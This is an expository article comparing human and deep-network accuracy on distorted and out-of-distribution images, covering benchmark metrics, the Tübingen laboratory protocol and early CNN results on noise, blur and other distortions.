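# The robustness gap between human and machine vision on out-of-distribution images

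## What the robustness gap is and why it needs a human measurement

An image classifier is a computer program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of categories, such as "dog" or "airplane". Its builders train it on many labelled photographs and test it on new ones. Most classifiers do well when the test pictures resemble the training pictures, but worse when the test pictures are blurred, noisy, low in contrast or drawn by hand. People cope with many of these changes. The robustness gap is the difference in accuracy between people and a model on the same unusual images.

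The robustness gap is the difference between human and model accuracy on out-of-distribution images, so calculating it requires measuring both. Researchers routinely measure model accuracy, but they measure human accuracy much less often. In *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021) pointed out that most published image sets for testing out-of-distribution robustness had no human data.

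### Images from outside the training distribution

The standard training collection is ImageNet, about 1.3 million photographs in 1,000 categories, with a further 50,000 validation photographs for testing. Statisticians treat such photographs as draws from a probability distribution, here the training distribution. If X is an image and Y its correct label, the distribution of image-label pairs splits into two factors:

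P(X, Y) = P(X) · P(Y | X)

P(X) describes which images turn up and how often, and P(Y | X) describes which label belongs to a given image. Under covariate shift, P(X) changes between training and testing while P(Y | X) stays the same. For example, ImageNet contains hardly any photographs of buses in heavy digital snow, but such a photograph still shows a bus. Out-of-distribution (OOD) images are test images that have shifted in this way. Geirhos and colleagues describe them as images that still have a correct category but differ from the training data in some of their image statistics.

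The requirement on P(Y | X) is hard to check for images that almost never occur in the training data, because that data cannot settle their labels. The designer of the test set settles them instead, usually by distorting a photograph of a known object, such as a bus, and keeping the label "bus". This works while the bus remains visible. With enough noise, the picture becomes grey static but is still labelled "bus". P(Y | X) has then changed, because the picture no longer makes "bus" more likely than "dog". The noise setting alone does not show where that happens. A test with people shows where it happens for human vision, though a program might still extract information that people cannot.

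### The models

A convolutional network (CNN) passes small filters over the image. Each filter responds to a local pattern, such as an edge, and later layers combine these responses into larger patterns. AlexNet, which won the 2012 ImageNet competition, and ResNet-50, a common reference model, are both CNNs. A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and, at every layer, recomputes its description of each patch from a weighted mix of all the patches, so it can relate distant parts of the image from the first layer on.

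A contrastive self-supervised model learns image features without category labels. Training makes two altered copies of each photograph, for example by cropping and recolouring it, and adjusts the network so that the two copies have similar features and copies of different photographs have dissimilar ones. Researchers then use labelled images to train a simple classifier on these features. CLIP, an image-text model from OpenAI, learns from captioned images collected from the web. Its training brings the features of each image closer to those of its own caption and moves them away from those of other captions. To classify an image with CLIP, the user writes a phrase for each category and chooses the category whose phrase best matches the image.

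These descriptions overlap because "convolutional" and "transformer" refer to a network's architecture, while "contrastive" and "image-text" refer to what it learns from. The amount of training data can vary independently of both.

### The 2015 claim of superhuman accuracy

*Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported a top-5 error of 4.94% on the ImageNet test set for a combination of six CNNs, compared with 5.1% for humans. Top-5 error is the share of images for which the correct label is not among five guesses. The paper presented its result as the first to surpass people on this task.

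The 5.1% human error rate reported in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) is one person's score. This annotator practised on 500 images and then labelled 1,500 test images, with all 1,000 categories listed on the screen and 13 example photographs beside each. A second annotator, who practised on only 100 images and labelled 258, got 12.0% wrong, more than double the first annotator's error rate. Nearly half of the second annotator's errors came from failing to notice that the right category was on the list. The best 2013 competition entry trained on the official data had an error rate of 11.7%, which would already have put it ahead of the second annotator.

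The network's lead of 0.16 percentage points is also smaller than the sampling error. An error rate of 5.1% measured on 1,500 images has a margin of error of roughly one percentage point either way.

The labels were also less reliable than they seemed. Russakovsky and colleagues found 5 wrong labels among the 1,500 images, or 0.3%. In *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026) relabelled the whole validation set with trained annotators. They judged about 12% of the original labels incorrect, found more than one valid label for a third of the images, and found no valid label for 3.8%. The two error estimates cover different images and use different standards, so they do not directly contradict each other, but even the lower estimate of 0.3% is larger than the network's lead.

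The types of error are more informative than the totals. Of the first annotator's mistakes, 37% involved fine distinctions such as breeds of dog, and another 24% came from not knowing that a category was available. These are mostly gaps in knowledge and have little to do with eyesight. Of the images that GoogLeNet, the winning network of 2014, got wrong, 13% had a colour or contrast filter. Only one of the annotator's errors involved such a filter, and Russakovsky and colleagues did not blame the filter for it. Another 6% of GoogLeNet's errors involved paintings, sketches, plush toys and similar depictions, which caused the annotator no errors. So the comparison behind the claim of superhuman accuracy already contained signs of a robustness gap in people's favour. *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* itself warned that the result did not show machine vision to be better at recognising objects in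 general.

### Scores that use other networks as the yardstick

Later work on robustness moved to harder images and mostly compared networks with each other instead of with humans. *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the best-known example, ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, including noise, blur, fog and JPEG compression, to the ImageNet validation images at five severities each. The benchmark measures average performance under ordinary damage, not adversarial robustness, which concerns small changes tailored to fool a particular model.

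For each corruption c, the score adds up the model's error rates E over the five severities s and divides by the same sum for AlexNet:

CE(c) = [ Σ E(model, s, c) ] ÷ [ Σ E(AlexNet, s, c) ]

The mean corruption error is the mean of the 15 values, expressed as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction. ResNet-50 scores 76.7, which means that its errors average about 77% of AlexNet's. Dividing by AlexNet's error rates is useful because fog hides objects more than a change of brightness does, which makes the raw error rates hard to compare. Hendrycks and Dietterich remark that any baseline will do, even one that is always wrong. That is reasonable for ranking networks, but it also means that the score doesn't measure how hard the images are for people.

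They nevertheless concluded that supposedly superhuman classifiers were "decidedly subhuman", because a second version of the score, which counts only the accuracy a model loses relative to clean images, had hardly improved between AlexNet and ResNet. That calculation compares networks only with one another. For the human side they relied on everyday experience, such as people's ease with new Instagram filters, and on earlier studies. The conclusion is probably right for many of the corruptions. But they describe the severities as running from "negligible to pulverizing", and the score cannot show where in that range people begin to fail. A severity at which nothing is recognisable adds nearly the same error to the model's total and AlexNet's, which pushes the model's score towards 100 however good the model is. Xu, Dickens and colleagues (2026), in *Do Machines Fail Like Humans?*, also object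 that the resulting scale reflects the quirks of the reference network. Human error rates could replace AlexNet's in the denominator if someone collected them.

Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) noted in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* that a model that is better at ordinary images will usually be better at unusual ones too, even without any special robustness. In their example, one model's accuracy falls from 80% on the ordinary test set to 75% on the shifted one, while another's falls from 90% to 76%. The second model is more accurate on the shifted images, even though its accuracy dropped by 14 points compared with 5 for the first.

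To separate the two effects, they plotted ordinary accuracy against shifted accuracy for 78 standard ImageNet-trained models and fitted a trend line, after rescaling the axes so that the relation was close to straight. Let β(x) be the shifted accuracy that this line predicts for a model with ordinary accuracy x. The effective robustness of a model f is then the distance above or below the line:

ρ(f) = acc₂(f) − β(acc₁(f))

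where acc₁ is accuracy on the ordinary test set and acc₂ accuracy on the shifted one. Across 204 models and 213 test conditions, Taori and colleagues found that most techniques for improving robustness gave little or no effective robustness on unmodified photographs from new sources. Training on much more data was the main exception, and an inconsistent one. On ImageNetV2, a newly collected version of the ImageNet test set, the best such model cut the expected drop from 8.6 points to 7.5.

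ρ is good for comparing training methods, but it doesn't show how a model compares with people, because the trend line is fitted only to networks. If all 78 standard models share a weakness, the line already reflects it, so another model with the same weakness gets a ρ of zero. A model with a ρ of +10 is ten points better than typical networks of the same ordinary accuracy, but people might still be thirty points better than that model, or worse than it.

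Taori and colleagues do have an absolute ideal, a model that loses no accuracy under the shift. They justify it by arguing that people had reviewed the labels of the shifted sets and that people lose little accuracy themselves. They support the second claim with an experiment on ImageNetV2, one of their seven natural shifts.

Volkov and colleagues have since weakened the argument from reviewed labels. They took the images on which two strong models agreed and counted how often the shared answer contradicted the label. The rate was 11.2% for ImageNetV2, against 4.7% for the relabelled ImageNet images. For ImageNet-A, which includes only photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified, it was 14.8% against 2.6%. They attribute the excess to wrong labels, which assumes that the two models behave the same way on both sets. That is doubtful, particularly for ImageNet-A, because images chosen because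 one network misclassified them may well lead others to make the same mistake. Testing people on the same images would help separate hard images from wrong labels.

### What goes wrong without the human figure

Human accuracy needs to be measured because the most common mistake is to assume that it is near 100%. Xu and colleagues reanalysed the laboratory data from the 17-dataset study by Geirhos and colleagues, in which people chose among 16 everyday categories. The reanalysis covered 65 distorted conditions, each a single level of one distortion, such as one strength of blur. For each condition, Xu and colleagues compared the accuracies of four observers with 28 accuracies on undistorted images. Human accuracy differed significantly from the undistorted level in 58 of the 65 conditions. The average accuracy on undistorted images, which they report on a log-odds scale, corresponds to about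 89% correct.

The 7 exceptions were the weakest blur, the weakest scrambling of the image's spatial structure, two weak levels of a local warping called "eidolon", a quarter turn in either direction, and sketches. The test is imprecise because each condition had only four observers. The difference was significant at the weakest level of eidolon warping but not at the next two, and it was significant in the noise series even at a noise level of zero. The exact count of 7 is therefore not very reliable, and a significant difference may not be large.

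More importantly, the reanalysis found that human accuracy was significantly above chance (1 in 16) in only 54 of the 65 conditions. In the other 11, people did not do detectably better than guessing. These were extreme settings: the lowest contrast, the strongest blur, the strongest noise, the two most severe levels of a filter that leaves only fine detail, and six strong levels of eidolon warping. Averaging a model's accuracy over all severities penalises it for failing on images that nobody in the experiment could reliably recognise.

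Wrong labels also penalize models unfairly, and selecting for difficulty makes them more common. A benchmark that keeps the images models get "wrong" will also keep mislabeled images that the models classified correctly. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) estimates that about 36% of the labels in one such benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, are wrong. The estimate is rough because it relies on a single volunteer for the images from outside ImageNet, but even half that rate would be a serious problem.

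The opposite error is to call a model robust because it beats other models, even though people do far better than all of them. Both errors can arise from identical scores, as an invented example shows. Suppose a model has 60% accuracy on each of two image sets, A and B, while people have 95% on A and 45% on B. Suppose also that AlexNet gets 80% of the images in each set wrong, and that the trend among ordinary networks predicts 50% accuracy for a model of this kind.

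| Invented example | Set A | Set B |
|---|---|---|
| Model accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| Error relative to AlexNet | 50 | 50 |
| Effective robustness | +10 points | +10 points |
| Human accuracy | 95% | 45% |
| Robustness gap (people minus model) | 35 points | −15 points |

Any measure that doesn't use human results gives the same value for A and B. On set A the model misses eight times as many images as people do (40% against 5%), so it clearly has room to improve. On set B it is more accurate than people (60% against 45%), and its remaining errors may be on images that contain too little to recognise. Averaging the two sets would give a gap of 10 points, which describes neither set. The model may also still miss images in set B that people recognise, since the 60% it gets right need not include the 45% that they get right.

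## How observers are tested in the laboratory

A person's measured accuracy depends on the test conditions, and may be higher with a longer look at each picture, a shorter list of answers or more practice. Researchers at the University of Tübingen developed a protocol that holds these conditions constant. In *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks* (2018), Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues used it to test twelve kinds of distortion. Geirhos and colleagues used a slightly modified version in 2021 for their 17 image sets.

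### One trial

A small square appears in the centre of a grey screen for 300 milliseconds, and the observer looks at it. The test image replaces the square for 200 milliseconds, followed immediately by a patch of noise for another 200. Then 16 icons appear, and the observer has 1.5 seconds to click on the category that best fits the image: airplane, bear, bicycle, bird, boat, bottle, car, cat, chair, clock, dog, elephant, keyboard, knife, oven or truck. The next trial starts whether or not the observer has clicked, so every trial lasts 2.2 seconds.

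The square draws the eyes to the spot where the image will appear. The image covers 3 by 3 degrees of visual angle, which is about 5.6 cm wide at the 107 cm viewing distance used in 2021. Eyesight is sharpest at the centre of gaze and falls off quickly around it, so a small central image lets observers use their best vision without moving their eyes.

The short exposure is meant to make the comparison with networks fair. Standard image classifiers are feedforward, meaning that information passes through them once, from input to output. Unlike these networks, the brain also has many connections from later stages of visual processing back to earlier ones, which might help a person refine a first impression of a blurred object. Earlier research had shown that people can reliably identify objects in ordinary photographs in under 200 milliseconds. Vision scientists call this ability core object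 recognition, and many think it relies mainly on feedforward processing.

The brain can go on processing an image after it disappears, so the 200-millisecond image is followed by a patch of noise, called a backward mask, which gives the visual system something new to process. The mask has a 1/f spectrum, meaning that the strength of its light-dark variations is inversely proportional to their spatial frequency f, so coarse variations are stronger than fine ones. Photographs have roughly the same spectrum, so the mask resembles a photograph in its mix of coarse and fine detail but contains no object.

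How well the mask works is uncertain. Geirhos and colleagues wrote in 2018 that it minimises feedback "as much as psychophysically possible", but they also cited a critical assessment of the reasoning behind this step. For the last six of the twelve experiments, which included blur and rotation, they strengthened the mask by multiplying its pixel values by four. Observers in the first six, which included noise and contrast, may have had slightly more useful processing time, so human scores from the two halves are not strictly comparable. Both sets of experiments measure what people recognise at a glance. Geirhos and colleagues acknowledged in 2021 that people might do better with more time, and the LAION-C study, which introduced a later set of distorted images, allowed a longer exposure.

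Observers must choose one of the 16 categories, guessing when unsure. If they could answer "don't know", a cautious person would score lower than a bold one with the same eyesight. Forced guessing removes that difference and puts chance performance at 6.25%. The categories are ones people use spontaneously. For example, most people who see a German shepherd call it a dog. This avoids the fine distinctions that led the first ImageNet annotator to make mistakes.

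Scoring is still slightly biased against people, because a trial without a click counts as an error and a network always answers. In the 2018 experiments, observers did not click on 1.91% of trials on average, according to the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, so missed clicks lowered average human accuracy by at most about two percentage points.

### The session

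In 2021, each observer sat alone in a darkened room in front of a calibrated 22-inch monitor. The monitor refreshed 120 times a second, so an exposure of 200 milliseconds lasted exactly 24 frames.

Low-contrast images show why calibration matters. To reduce an image to contrast c, the experimenters replaced each pixel value v, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), with

c · v + (1 − c) / 2

At a contrast of 1%, black becomes 0.495 and white becomes 0.505, so the whole picture uses only about four neighbouring shades out of 256 grey levels. Glare from a window could make it invisible, and the human score would then partly depend on the lighting in the room. The file format may also matter. Three observers repeated the 2018 contrast experiment with losslessly saved images instead of JPEGs and scored 2.68% higher on average, but they had also done the task about six months earlier, so practice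 may explain some of the improvement.

Before the 2021 experiments, observers read a Snellen eye chart to show that their eyesight was normal or corrected to normal. They also named all 16 categories on the response screen, which ruled out misunderstandings about the icons. Then they did 320 practice trials, in four blocks of 80, on undistorted images that did not appear again in the experiment. After each practice trial, the screen highlighted the correct category, and a beep marked a wrong or missing answer. Observers had only 1.5 seconds to find and click an icon, so this practice made it less likely that slow clicking would be counted as poor vision.

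The experimenters switched this feedback off for the real trials. Feedback on distorted images could have trained observers to recognise distorted objects, and an ImageNet-trained model gets no such training before its test. Observers did see their overall score after each block of 80 trials, when they could also take a break. They received €10 an hour or course credit, plus a bonus of up to €15. The bonus began at an accuracy 15% below the average of the previous experiment and reached its maximum at 15% above it. It gave observers a reason to keep concentrating, which matters because a careless click looks the same in the data as a failure to recognise the object.

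A typical experiment had 1,280 trials: 16 categories, 8 levels of distortion and 10 images for each combination. That takes 47 minutes without breaks.

### Getting the same answer from a 1,000-class model

A model trained on ImageNet produces a probability for each of 1,000 classes, which include dog breeds but no general "dog" class. The researchers converted these probabilities into a choice among the 16 categories using WordNet, a database of English words that records which things are kinds of other things. WordNet lists a German shepherd as a kind of dog, so that class counts as "dog". In the 2021 version, the 16 categories cover 227 of the 1,000 classes. The conversion ignores the probabilities for the rest, such as "toaster", which people can't choose either because the response screen has no icon for them.

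The researchers then had to combine the probabilities within each category. The obvious method, used in the published 2018 results, is to add them. But ImageNet has over a hundred breeds of dog, and other categories have far fewer classes. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that a model is shown a blurred image of a knife, and that "dog" has 100 classes and "knife" has one. The remaining probability goes to classes outside these two categories.

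| Invented example | Dog (100 classes) | Knife (1 class) |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of each class | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| Sum | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Average | 0.004 | 0.20 |

The model assigns "knife" fifty times the probability of any single breed of dog. Summing still gives the answer "dog", because the small probabilities of the 100 breeds add up to more than the probability of "knife". If an image gave the model no information, so that every class had a probability of 0.001, summing would always favour "dog", while averaging would leave all the categories tied.

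Adding the probabilities of separate classes is normally correct, and it would be correct here if the test contained 100 dogs for every knife, as a collection with equally many pictures per class would. The laboratory test instead shows equally many images from each of the 16 categories. Bayes' rule gives the correction. Write p(c | x) for the model's probability of class c given image x. In training, each class had a prior probability of about 1/1000. In the test, each category C has a prior of 1/16, which its |C| classes share equally, so each class has a prior of 1/(16 · |C|). Replacing the old prior with the new one multiplies each class probability by the ratio of the two:

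q(c | x) ∝ p(c | x) · [1 / (16 · |C|)] ÷ [1 / 1000] ∝ p(c | x) / |C|

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to" and drops factors that are the same for every class. Adding up the corrected values within a category gives

q(C | x) ∝ (1 / |C|) · Σ p(c | x)

which is the average of the original class probabilities. Geirhos and colleagues used this rule in 2021 and described it as optimal. The choice can matter a good deal: for a ResNet-50 on distorted images, summing understated accuracy by up to 10 points in some conditions and overstated it by up to 4 in others.

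The proof of optimality assumes that the model's probabilities are correct for the given image, which is doubtful for distorted images. According to the supplement to *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, all three networks became more certain again at some of the higher levels of noise and eidolon distortion. Averaging removes the advantage of categories with many classes, but it can't correct misplaced confidence.

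Geirhos and colleagues could instead have retrained each model's last layer to choose among the 16 categories directly. They decided against this because retraining involves further choices, such as which images to use, that could bias the results. In ShuffleNet, a small CNN, the last layer contains more than half of the parameters, so retraining it would produce a substantially different model.

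The 2018 experiments used photographs from ImageNet's training set, and the 2021 study adapted twelve of its image sets from those experiments. ImageNet-trained models had therefore already learned from the undistorted originals, which still gave them an advantage over the observers, who were seeing the pictures for the first time. This advantage is probably largest at weak distortion levels, where the test image is close to the original.

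### From near-perfect to chance

In 2018, Geirhos and colleagues tested most distortions at seven or eight levels, from the full image to one with very little signal left. The contrast levels, for example, were 100, 50, 30, 15, 10, 5, 3 and 1%. A test at a single level could easily miss a large difference between people and models, because both score near their maximum when the distortion is too weak and near chance when it is too strong. The level at which they differ most is hard to predict and may change from one model to the next.

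Testing a full range of distortion levels also lets researchers compare observers in units of the distortion itself. If people reach 50% accuracy at a contrast of 5% and a model reaches it only at 15%, the model needs three times as much contrast. This ratio can be easier to interpret than a difference in accuracy, which depends on the distortion level the experimenter chose. Good scores at the easy end of the range also confirm that observers understood the task and that the model's 1,000 classes map sensibly onto the 16 categories. Chance performance at the hard end shows that human vision has reached its limit under these viewing conditions.

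Images may already be altered at the weakest level of a distortion. In the noise experiment, the researchers first converted every image to greyscale and cut its contrast to 30%, so pixel values ranged from 0.35 to 0.65. This left room to add noise of up to 0.35 in either direction without going past black or white. Even at a noise level of zero, the images were grey and low in contrast, which may explain the drop in human accuracy that Xu and colleagues found at that level.

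The human results also determine which levels count towards a model's score. In the 2021 benchmark, Geirhos and colleagues left out the easiest level of each parametric or two-level distortion because it does not test robustness. They also left out every level at which average human accuracy fell below 20%. These two exclusions remove 12 and 20 levels respectively from the 73 in those twelve sets, leaving 41. The second exclusion makes sense for studying whether models make human-like errors, since people who are guessing make random errors. It is a drawback when comparing accuracy, though, because it discards the levels at which a model might recognise objects that people cannot.

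### Why observers need to see the same images

In 2018 each observer saw a different random selection from a pool of 213,555 photographs. This works well for estimating average accuracy, because one person's unusually easy or hard selection has little effect on the overall result. However, it does not show whether two people find the same images difficult.

Error consistency measures how much two observers agree on individual images beyond what their accuracy alone predicts, so both observers must respond to the same images. Suppose two observers each recognise 80 of the same 100 images. They may have missed the same 20, which would suggest that something about those images makes them hard for people, or they may have missed 40 different images between them. Experimenters couldn't distinguish these cases if each observer had seen a different set of images.

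A researcher could still run a network on each observer's own selection of images and compare the network's errors with that observer's. But the result would have no human benchmark, and low agreement between a person and a network means little until we know how well two people agree.

For this reason Geirhos and colleagues tested the twelve distortions from 2018 again, showing the same images to four observers per distortion. They also corrected a smaller mismatch in image size. In the first half of the 2018 experiments, people saw images of 256 by 256 pixels while the networks received only the central 224 by 224, so people could see objects near the edge that were missing from the network's input. In 2021 both received 224 by 224 pixels. For each of the remaining five sets, such as sketches and silhouettes, between five and ten observers also saw the same images.

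Showing all observers the same selection reduces the variety of photographs. With 160 images per level, four observers cover only 160 different photographs per level, instead of up to 640 with separate selections. The human average therefore depends more on which photographs the experimenters happened to pick. This choice has less effect on the gap between people and a model, since the model classifies the same photographs.

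Sharing the images also makes the human data reusable. The software package *modelvshuman* combines all 17 image sets with the laboratory results, so developers can compare new models with the original observers without repeating the experiments.

### Few observers or many

Four people per distortion is a very small sample by the standards of most psychology. The 2021 total of 90 observers is the sum over all 17 image sets, so anyone who took part in two of them would count twice. Geirhos and colleagues defend this small-N design, in which a few people each do many trials under tight control. The alternative is crowdsourcing, in which many people each do a few trials at home on their own computers.

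Smith and Little (2018), in *Small is beautiful*, defend the small-N design by arguing that larger samples do not make up for weak measurement or poor experimental control. If a thousand participants had badly adjusted screens, the large sample would make the estimate more precise but would not remove the bias caused by the screens. In a crowdsourced study the experimenter also has little control over viewing distance or eyesight, and cannot stop participants from doing something else at the same time. Distraction probably lowers the human score, and a computer that leaves an image on the screen too long may raise it, but these effects need not cancel out.

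Running many trials per person also lets researchers study individuals. With 160 images at each level, the margin of error for one observer's accuracy is about 8 percentage points at worst, so each person has a usable accuracy curve and each additional observer repeats the experiment. In a crowdsourced study where each participant does 20 trials spread over eight levels, a person gives only two or three answers per level. Only the average across participants is then informative, and it can mislead. If half the participants recognised everything up to a certain noise level and nothing beyond it, and the other half had a much higher limit, average accuracy between the two limits would be 50%, even though each participant recognised either everything or nothing there.

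More trials per observer cannot show how people outside the sample would perform. All the observers in 2018 were students between 19 and 28 years old, and one of them, who co-wrote the study, took part in nine of the twelve experiments. The offer of course credit suggests that many of the 2021 observers were students too. Observers in both years had normal or corrected eyesight and completed several hundred practice trials, and those in 2021 also had a financial incentive to concentrate. Older people, or people who had never done such a task, might well score lower. The small-N approach is safest where people differ little, as they may in detecting a faint pattern. Object recognition also draws on experience, for instance with drawings or with particular styles of oven and keyboard, and four students from one university are unlikely to cover the range of experience in the general population.

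The choice of observers matters more when the gap between people and models is small. If people beat a network by 30 points, a difference of a few points between students and everyone else would not change the conclusion. But if a model beats four trained students by two points, the result may depend on which four students took part.

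## Laboratory comparisons with ImageNet-trained convolutional networks

Some of the first controlled comparisons of people and deep networks on distorted images appeared in 2017 and 2018. They tested CNNs designed between 2012 and 2015 and trained on ImageNet, and sometimes also on a few distorted images. The results show how far those networks fell short of people, though newer models may do much better. They still matter because later studies reused many of the same distortions, and because researchers still disagree about why the networks failed.

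### Blur and noise

Dodge and Karam (2017), in *A Study and Comparison of Human and Deep Learning Recognition Performance*, asked 15 crowd workers to tell apart ten dog breeds. The workers first looked through 25 example photographs of each breed and could look at them again while answering. They had no time limit and took a median of six seconds per undistorted image. Dodge and Karam dropped one worker who scored 8% on undistorted images, below the 10% expected from guessing. The others averaged 92.9%.

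VGG16, Inception v3 and ResNet-50 did about as well as people on the undistorted photographs, but people did far better under blur and noise. Dodge and Karam then fine-tuned the networks, continuing their training on new images, half of them blurred or noisy. Fine-tuning helped, but people still did clearly better.

In *Can the early human visual system compete with Deep Neural Networks?*, Dodge and Karam (2017) moved the test into a laboratory to control the viewing conditions. Eight observers saw each image for 100 milliseconds, too short for an eye movement, and chose among eight easy categories such as elephant and flamingo. They classified 99.3% of the undistorted images correctly, and they again did much better on distorted images than networks trained only on clean ones. Networks fine-tuned on distorted images came close to human accuracy at most distortion levels, but people were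 still more accurate at the strongest.

The second experiment makes it unlikely that people outperformed the networks only because they had unlimited time to inspect the images. It doesn't isolate the first pass of visual processing, though, because each picture was followed by a plain cross instead of a backward mask. The easy categories also helped the networks. Dodge and Karam suspected that colour alone might be enough to recognise some categories.

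Both experiments first showed each image at its strongest distortion. If the observer answered correctly, Dodge and Karam assumed that they would also recognise every milder version. If not, the image came back later with less distortion. This kept people from remembering a clear version of the picture, but it also let lucky guesses raise the scores. Someone guessing blindly among ten breeds would score about 41% (1 − 0.9⁵) at the mildest of five levels, because one correct guess in five attempts is enough, compared with 10% for a single guess.

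The networks took the same test, but those trained only on clean images assigned most of the heavily distorted pictures to one or two breeds. A network that keeps giving the same wrong answer gains nothing from extra attempts, so the procedure probably exaggerated the gap at mild levels. The procedure can't explain the human lead at the strongest level, where only the first answer counts. Dodge and Karam followed these papers with a further comparison in a journal, *Human and DNN Classification Performance on Images With Quality Distortions* (2019).

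### From four distortions to twelve

In *Comparing deep neural networks against humans*, Geirhos, Janssen and colleagues (2017) used the Tübingen protocol to compare people with AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. For the noise experiment, they scaled pixel values from 0 to 1 and added a random amount between −w and w to each.

| Accuracy | No noise (w = 0) | Mild noise (w = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80.5% | 75.1% |
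| VGG-16 | 89.9% | 44.0% |
| GoogLeNet | 81.7% | 34.0% |
| AlexNet | 70.0% | 19.3% |

VGG-16 started nine points ahead of people and ended 31 points behind. At w = 0.35, people were 45.6% accurate. Geirhos and colleagues also looked for the noise level at which each network was about that accurate, which was w = 0.10 for VGG-16, 0.08 for GoogLeNet and 0.06 for AlexNet. People therefore achieved about the same accuracy as the networks with noise 3.5 to 6 times as wide.

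Eidolon warping produced a similar gap. At a medium strength, people got 75.3% right and the three networks averaged 38.3%. At low contrast, the gap in these 2017 tests also depended on the network. AlexNet and GoogLeNet lost accuracy faster than people did, but VGG-16 kept up with them, and at 1% contrast it still scored 17.5% while people were at chance.

The larger study, *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, covered twelve distortions in 82,880 trials, and included some of the earlier experiments. It compared people with GoogLeNet, VGG-19 and ResNet-152. Accuracy was similar for greyscale images and for images with every colour switched to its opposite. People did better on the other ten distortions. Their lead was small for:

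- low contrast
- phase noise, which shifts the wave patterns that make up an image
- power equalisation, which gives every image the same average mix of coarse and fine detail

It was larger for uniform noise, blur, high-pass filtering (which leaves only fine detail), rotation and the three versions of eidolon warping.

Dodge and Karam objected that people in the Tübingen experiments had seen blur and noise before and the networks hadn't, which was their reason for fine-tuning. Geirhos and colleagues replied that people recognised eidolons far better than the networks did, although nobody has had much practice with them. But eidolons are weak evidence for this reply because they are meant to resemble objects seen from the corner of the eye, which everyone has experience of. High-pass filtering and phase noise are better examples, since few people have seen anything like them outside a laboratory.

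The networks also failed in a peculiar way. When people couldn't recognise an image, they spread their guesses over many categories. The networks settled on one or two. Geirhos and colleagues measured this with the entropy of the answers,

H = −Σ p(i) · log₂ p(i)

where p(i) is the share of answers that go to category i. Sixteen equally common answers give 4 bits, two equally common answers give 1 bit, and a single repeated answer gives 0. At noise widths of 0.6 and above, AlexNet and GoogLeNet were close to 0 bits and called nearly everything a bottle. At 0.35, VGG-16 called 62.5% of the images dogs.

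Adding up class probabilities favours "dog", which may explain some of the dog answers, but the "bottle" answers are hard to explain that way. The answers also differed between networks and between distortions, and the frequency of each category in the training data didn't fully account for them.

### Training on the distortions

The 2018 study systematically tested whether training networks on distorted images would help. The researchers trained a ResNet-50 with 16 outputs from scratch on about a fifth of ImageNet, once for each distortion. With only 16 outputs, the network didn't need a conversion from 1,000 classes, which could have skewed the results. For each distortion, the table compares people with two networks, one trained on ordinary colour photographs and one trained on that distortion.

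| Test images | People | Trained on ordinary photographs | Trained on this distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast of 5% | 47.6% | 13.1% | 89.4% |
| Blur (7 pixels) | 49.8% | 21.1% | 92.6% |
| High-pass filter (0.7 pixels) | 48.5% | 18.9% | 78.4% |
| Phase noise (90°) | 57.4% | 23.3% | 81.4% |
| Quarter turn | 78.5% | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| Uniform noise (w = 0.35) | 45.6% | 6.2% | 80.3% |

The ordinary network identified 96.7% of undistorted colour photographs correctly, compared with 88.5% for people. On the distorted images, it scored 29 to 42 percentage points below people in every row of the table. The specialised networks beat people in every row, often by 30 points or more. So the distorted images still contained enough information to identify most of the objects, and a standard CNN could learn to use it.

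The three ready-made networks, which had trained on all of ImageNet, had a small gap at low contrast. The ResNet-50 figures, including the 34-point deficit at low contrast, come from one design and a smaller training set, and they don't apply to every CNN of the period.

The specialised networks were much less accurate on distortions they hadn't been trained on. Uniform noise changes every pixel by a random amount, while salt-and-pepper noise turns randomly chosen pixels black or white. The two look much alike to people. The network trained on uniform noise scored 80.3% on uniform noise but only 6.2% on salt-and-pepper noise, which is chance level. The one trained on salt-and-pepper noise scored 79.4% on salt-and-pepper noise and 10.2% on uniform noise.

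This failure is odd because the network had seen plenty of black and white specks in training. The strongest uniform noise turned 17% of pixels pure black or white at a width of 0.6 and 44% at 0.9. Training on more kinds of distortion didn't help much either. A network trained on everything except uniform noise reached 11.0% on it, and one trained on everything except salt-and-pepper noise reached 13.6% on that.

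The study has no human scores for salt-and-pepper noise. From an informal look at the images, the researchers expected people to do about as well on it as on uniform noise. This assumption seems reasonable, but it is untested, and the study's most famous result depends on it.

In a few cases, training on one distortion improved accuracy on others. The network trained on blur scored 40% on low-contrast images, compared with 13% for the ordinary network, and 47% on images with phase noise, compared with 23%. It stayed near chance on uniform noise. Other combinations reduced accuracy. For example, training on rotated images lowered accuracy on blurred ones from 21% to 8%. The networks trained only on noise could hardly recognise clean photographs, and the one trained on uniform noise got 8.1% of them right.

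### A second look at noise training

Three years later, Jang, McCormack and Tong (2021) came to a more hopeful conclusion in *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision and its neural responses*. They first compared 20 observers with eight networks, from AlexNet to ResNet-152, on 800 photographs in 16 categories. The photographs came from ImageNet's validation set, so the networks had not trained on them.

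Jang and colleagues tested two kinds of noise. In pixelated Gaussian noise, each pixel varies independently of its neighbours. In Fourier phase-scrambled noise, neighbouring pixels vary together, which produces cloudy patches with the same mix of coarse and fine detail as a photograph. They set the noise level by the image's share of the total, from 0 (only noise) to 1 (only the image), and estimated the share each observer and network needed to classify half the images correctly.

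| Signal needed for 50% accuracy | Pixelated noise | Cloudy noise |
|---|---|---|
| People | 0.255 | 0.315 |
| Eight networks (mean) | 0.535 | 0.446 |

A lower number is better, so people did better than the networks on both kinds of noise. Cloudy noise was harder for people, while pixelated noise was harder for seven of the eight networks.

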